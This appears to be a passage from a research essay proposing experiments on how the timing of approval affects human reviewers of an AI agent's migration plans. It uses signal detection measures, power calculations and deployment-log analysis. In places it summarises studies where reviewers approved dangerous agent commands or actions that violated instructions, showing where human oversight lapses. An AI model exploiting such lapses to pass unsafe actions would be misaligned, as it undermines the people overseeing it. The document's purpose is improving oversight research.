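In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules decided earlier than the others, but they also decided about whole classes of actions. Yan suggests that future experiments vary the timing of decisions. One way is to show every reviewer the same migration plans and randomly tell them that the agent will start immediately, in a day or in two weeks.

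The plans should have the same wording in every group. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to check recommendations and varied the thoroughness of the verification claimed in an accompanying text. As the text grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently, but if the plan looked more thorough in one group, that difference could hide an effect of delay or be mistaken for one.

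The database should stay the same too. The agent could work on a frozen copy, and the researchers would tell reviewers that it will not change.

### Separating the delays

In Morogoro, a longer wait before execution meant a shorter wait after it. To separate the two, the researchers can also vary when reviewers learn the result. This table gives the wait between execution and result in each of six groups:

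| Agent starts | Result two weeks after the decision | Result four weeks after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| In a day | 13 days | 27 days |
| In two weeks | None | 2 weeks |

Approval rates will differ only between rows if only the execution delay matters, and only between columns if only the date of the result matters. If people mainly dislike waiting once the agent has acted, rates will differ between both rows and columns, but the two groups with a two-week wait will match. A mixture of these effects would be harder to separate. Everyone should get their money on the same day, after four weeks, so that impatience for the money can't affect the comparison.

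Among reviewers whose agent starts after a delay, half would give binding approval and half could withdraw their approval. When the agent starts at once, there is no time to withdraw, so this distinction doesn't apply. Half of all reviewers would judge each plan as a whole, and the other half would judge its steps one by one. Both groups must decide in the same session, so that the reviewers judging steps don't also decide later.

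Reviewers whose agent starts after a delay judge the same plans again just before it starts, without a reminder of their first answers. If the first approval were fully binding, the second answer would change nothing, and reviewers might not take it seriously. The researchers could tell them at the outset that the first answer decides nine plans in ten and the second decides the rest, chosen at random. This keeps the first approval nearly binding while giving both answers consequences.

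Some of the reviewers whose agent starts at once should also judge the plans twice, with only an unrelated task in between, to show how much repetition alone changes their judgments. Muda and colleagues had 85 people in such a control group, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a change of 0.4 standard deviations. But the change in their main experiment was only about 0.2 standard deviations, and under the same assumptions a test with 85 people would fail to detect a change that small more than half the time, so the new control group should be several times larger.

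### Risk tolerance or inattention?

Suppose reviewers approve 30% of flawed plans two weeks ahead and 20% just before the agent starts. They may be accepting more risk in advance or reading less carefully. Signal detection theory can help distinguish these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people overseeing AI.

The theory assumes that each plan leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is. Sound plans make a better impression on average, but some flawed plans make a better impression than some sound ones. The reviewer approves any plan whose impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of sound and flawed plans. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative c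 means the reviewer leans towards approval.

Let H be the share of sound plans that reviewers approve and F the share of flawed ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52. (Many studies count catching a flaw as the success, which reverses the sign of c.)

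If reviewers approve 80% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones in advance, then

d′ = 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37

c = −½(0.84 − 0.52) = −0.16.

If they approve 70% and 20% at the moment of action, then

d′ = 0.52 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.37

c = −½(0.52 − 0.84) = +0.16.

They can tell the plans apart equally well on both occasions, and only the threshold has moved. Less careful reading would leave a different pattern, even with the same 30% of flawed plans approved:

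| Reviewers | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | d′ | c | Average value per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of action | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 | 3.8 |
| In advance, lower threshold | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 3.4 |
| In advance, worse at telling plans apart | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 | 1.7 |
| In advance, one plan in eight approved unread | 74% | 30% | 1.16 | −0.06 | 2.9 |

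The last column assumes that 12% of plans are flawed and uses the migration's gain of 10 units and loss of 100. The lower threshold reduces the payoff by only about 0.3 units per plan, while poorer judgement reduces it by about 2. So even if reviewers are bolder in advance, a company might gain more by getting them to read carefully.

In the last row, approving some plans unread lowers both d′ and c, so a drop in c could be partly due to inattention. The researchers should therefore record reading times and ask reviewers a few questions about each plan.

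In practice, changes in oversight often affect both d′ and c. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 92% of the legitimate actions and 55% of the violations. Those who saw a display linking each action to the relevant earlier steps approved 86% and 24%. These pooled rates give a d′ of 1.26 with the prompt and 1.77 with the display, and a c of −0.75 and −0.19, so the group with the display was both better at telling the actions apart and stricter.

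The threshold can also shift without a detectable change in people's ability to tell cases apart. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. AI recommendations lowered the evidence they needed to say "yes" by 0.19 to 0.34 on the c scale, depending on the display, with no significant change in d′ or overall accuracy. The 0.32 difference in the migration example is near the top of that range.

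A lower threshold still doesn't prove greater risk tolerance, because reviewers may simply believe that flaws are rarer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the threshold with the best average result. Applied to the migration, it tells a reviewer to refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed plan as from a sound one, where

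β = (0.88 / 0.12) × (10 / 100) = 0.73.

A reviewer who believes that only 5% of plans are flawed should instead use a β of 1.9, and so needs stronger evidence before refusing a plan. With a d′ of 1.37, this would move c from +0.23 to −0.47, more than twice the shift in the example, even if the reviewer's attitude to risk stayed the same.

Experimenters should therefore tell every reviewer the true share of flawed plans. They should also include some plans with a stated chance of failure, from perhaps 2% to 20%. The highest chance of failure that a reviewer accepts directly measures their risk tolerance, regardless of how well they spot flaws.

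### How many reviewers it would take

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five. If approval rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂ and each person makes one decision, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 reflects 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% approval takes 385 people per group by this formula, or about 390 by a slightly more exact version. Detecting a difference between 55% and 50% takes about 1,560 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

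Most studies so far have been much smaller. The last column below applies the same formula to their group sizes. This gives only a rough comparison, because these studies used other measures and most participants made several decisions.

| Study | People per group | Smallest detectable rise from 50% approval |
|---|---|---|
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 | 38 points |
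| Yan | 34–44 | about 30 points |
| Nikolov | 70 | 23 points |
| Cappelen and colleagues | about 500 | 9 points |

In the smallest of these studies, reviewers approved 24% of the unsafe actions with the linked display and 33% with a plain list of the same facts. After adjustment, the difference was a 7.9-point reduction, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the study did not establish whether the linked display lowered approval of unsafe actions.

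The proposed experiment has five main groups. In one, the plan starts immediately after approval. In the other four, approval is either binding or revocable, and the plan starts either a day or two weeks later. If each reviewer makes one decision, these groups would need about 1,950 reviewers in total to detect a 10-point difference, or 7,800 to detect a 5-point difference. The control group would need additional reviewers. The same people can be used to compare different dates for the result, and to compare whole-plan with step-by-step review. Testing whether step-by-step review changes the effect of delay would take about four times as many reviewers, assuming the change is as large as the effect itself.

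Having each person judge several plans reduces the number of people needed, although sixteen answers from one person give less information than one answer each from sixteen people. If a person's answers correlate at 0.2, having each person judge sixteen plans would reduce the 1,560 to about 390. The reduction is smaller for flawed plans, because only about two of the sixteen would be flawed. Detecting a difference between approving 30% and 20% of flawed plans would then take about 175 people per group.

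With 390 people per group, the researchers could estimate the difference in d′ to within about 0.2. They would easily detect a fall from 1.37 to 0.78, but could miss a slight loss of attention.

Asking the same people twice requires fewer participants than asking different people each time. If 20% of reviewers switch from approval to refusal as the start approaches and 10% switch the other way, about 230 people would be enough to detect the difference. The control group is still essential because some people would switch even if the start were no closer.

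### Making the review realistic

Reviewers should have something to lose, unlike the participants in Morogoro, Lublin and Norway. Each reviewer could begin with $40, and the researchers would pick one plan at random to determine the final payment. A reviewer who had approved that plan would gain $3 if it succeeded and lose $30 if it failed, the same ratio as the migration's gain and loss. A reviewer who had refused it would keep the $40.

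Professional reviewers are hard to recruit. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) relied mostly on master's students and had only 14 professionals, from three companies. It cites an earlier experiment on password storage in which students were a reasonable stand-in for professional developers. Benk and Miller's results also give some support for using students, because people with more relevant knowledge had a higher d′ but no different threshold. Still, at least some of the reviewers should be people who approve such plans at work, because students don't have to answer to a manager if a plan damages records.

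Anthropic has shown that a large test with paid professionals is possible. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate their d′ or c. The fall over the session is a reason to keep sessions short and randomize the order of the plans.

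Flawed plans should be uncommon in the experiment, as they presumably are at work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of visual searches, such as looking for weapons in scanned luggage. It found that people became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, and professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Small studies showed the largest shifts, so the true figure may be lower. An experiment in which half the plans are flawed could therefore make reviewers far more suspicious than they are at work.

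The threshold also moved more when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Such feedback could confound an experiment on delay, because reviewers whose agent starts at once could see how one plan turned out before judging the next. Reviewers should therefore make all their judgements before seeing any results.

With only two flawed plans per person, many reviewers will approve none or both, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number approved and 1 to the total, so none out of two becomes 0.5/3, or 17%. This correction is too crude to describe one reviewer, so the researchers should estimate d′ and c for each group with a model that allows for differences between people and plans.

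A company could also plant flawed plans in its reviewers' ordinary work and block any that they approve. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons into scanned bags. But planted targets can change behaviour. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra ones, apparently because targets then seemed more common. The company should therefore plant only a small number of flawed plans, and the same number for every group.

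### What deployment logs could add

Companies that sell agents have far more data than any experiment could collect. One analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If users could approve plans to run later, companies could use such logs to measure how often users approved them, how long they took to decide and how often they cancelled before the start. They could also compare the same person's decisions about immediate and scheduled plans.

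But plans that people schedule for later differ from plans they run at once. A team may schedule a migration for Friday night because it is dangerous, or a nightly tidy-up because it is too dull to watch. Approval rates could be lower or higher for scheduled plans even if timing had no effect on anyone's judgement. Comparing the same person's decisions doesn't solve this, because that person also chooses which plans to postpone.

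Anthropic's comparison of permission modes has a similar weakness, because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Automated review may well be safer, but some users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

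The people in the logs also change as they gain experience. Anthropic reports that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. If experienced users also schedule more plans, their habits could be mistaken for an effect of delay. Logs also omit some oversight, such as a colleague checking the work afterwards.

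Logs also don't record whether a plan was sound. If a reviewer refuses a plan, it never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have failed. Independent experts could grade a sample of approved and refused plans without knowing the reviewers' decisions. Their grades would let researchers estimate the reviewers' d′ and c.

The best experiment on a deployed product would randomise when the software requests approval. Once a team has scheduled a migration for Friday night, the software could randomly request approval either on Monday or just before the migration starts. The team would already have chosen the plan and the date, so the plans in the two groups would be alike on average. People asked on Friday might know more, so the request should show the same information on both days, and the experts should note any relevant changes in between.
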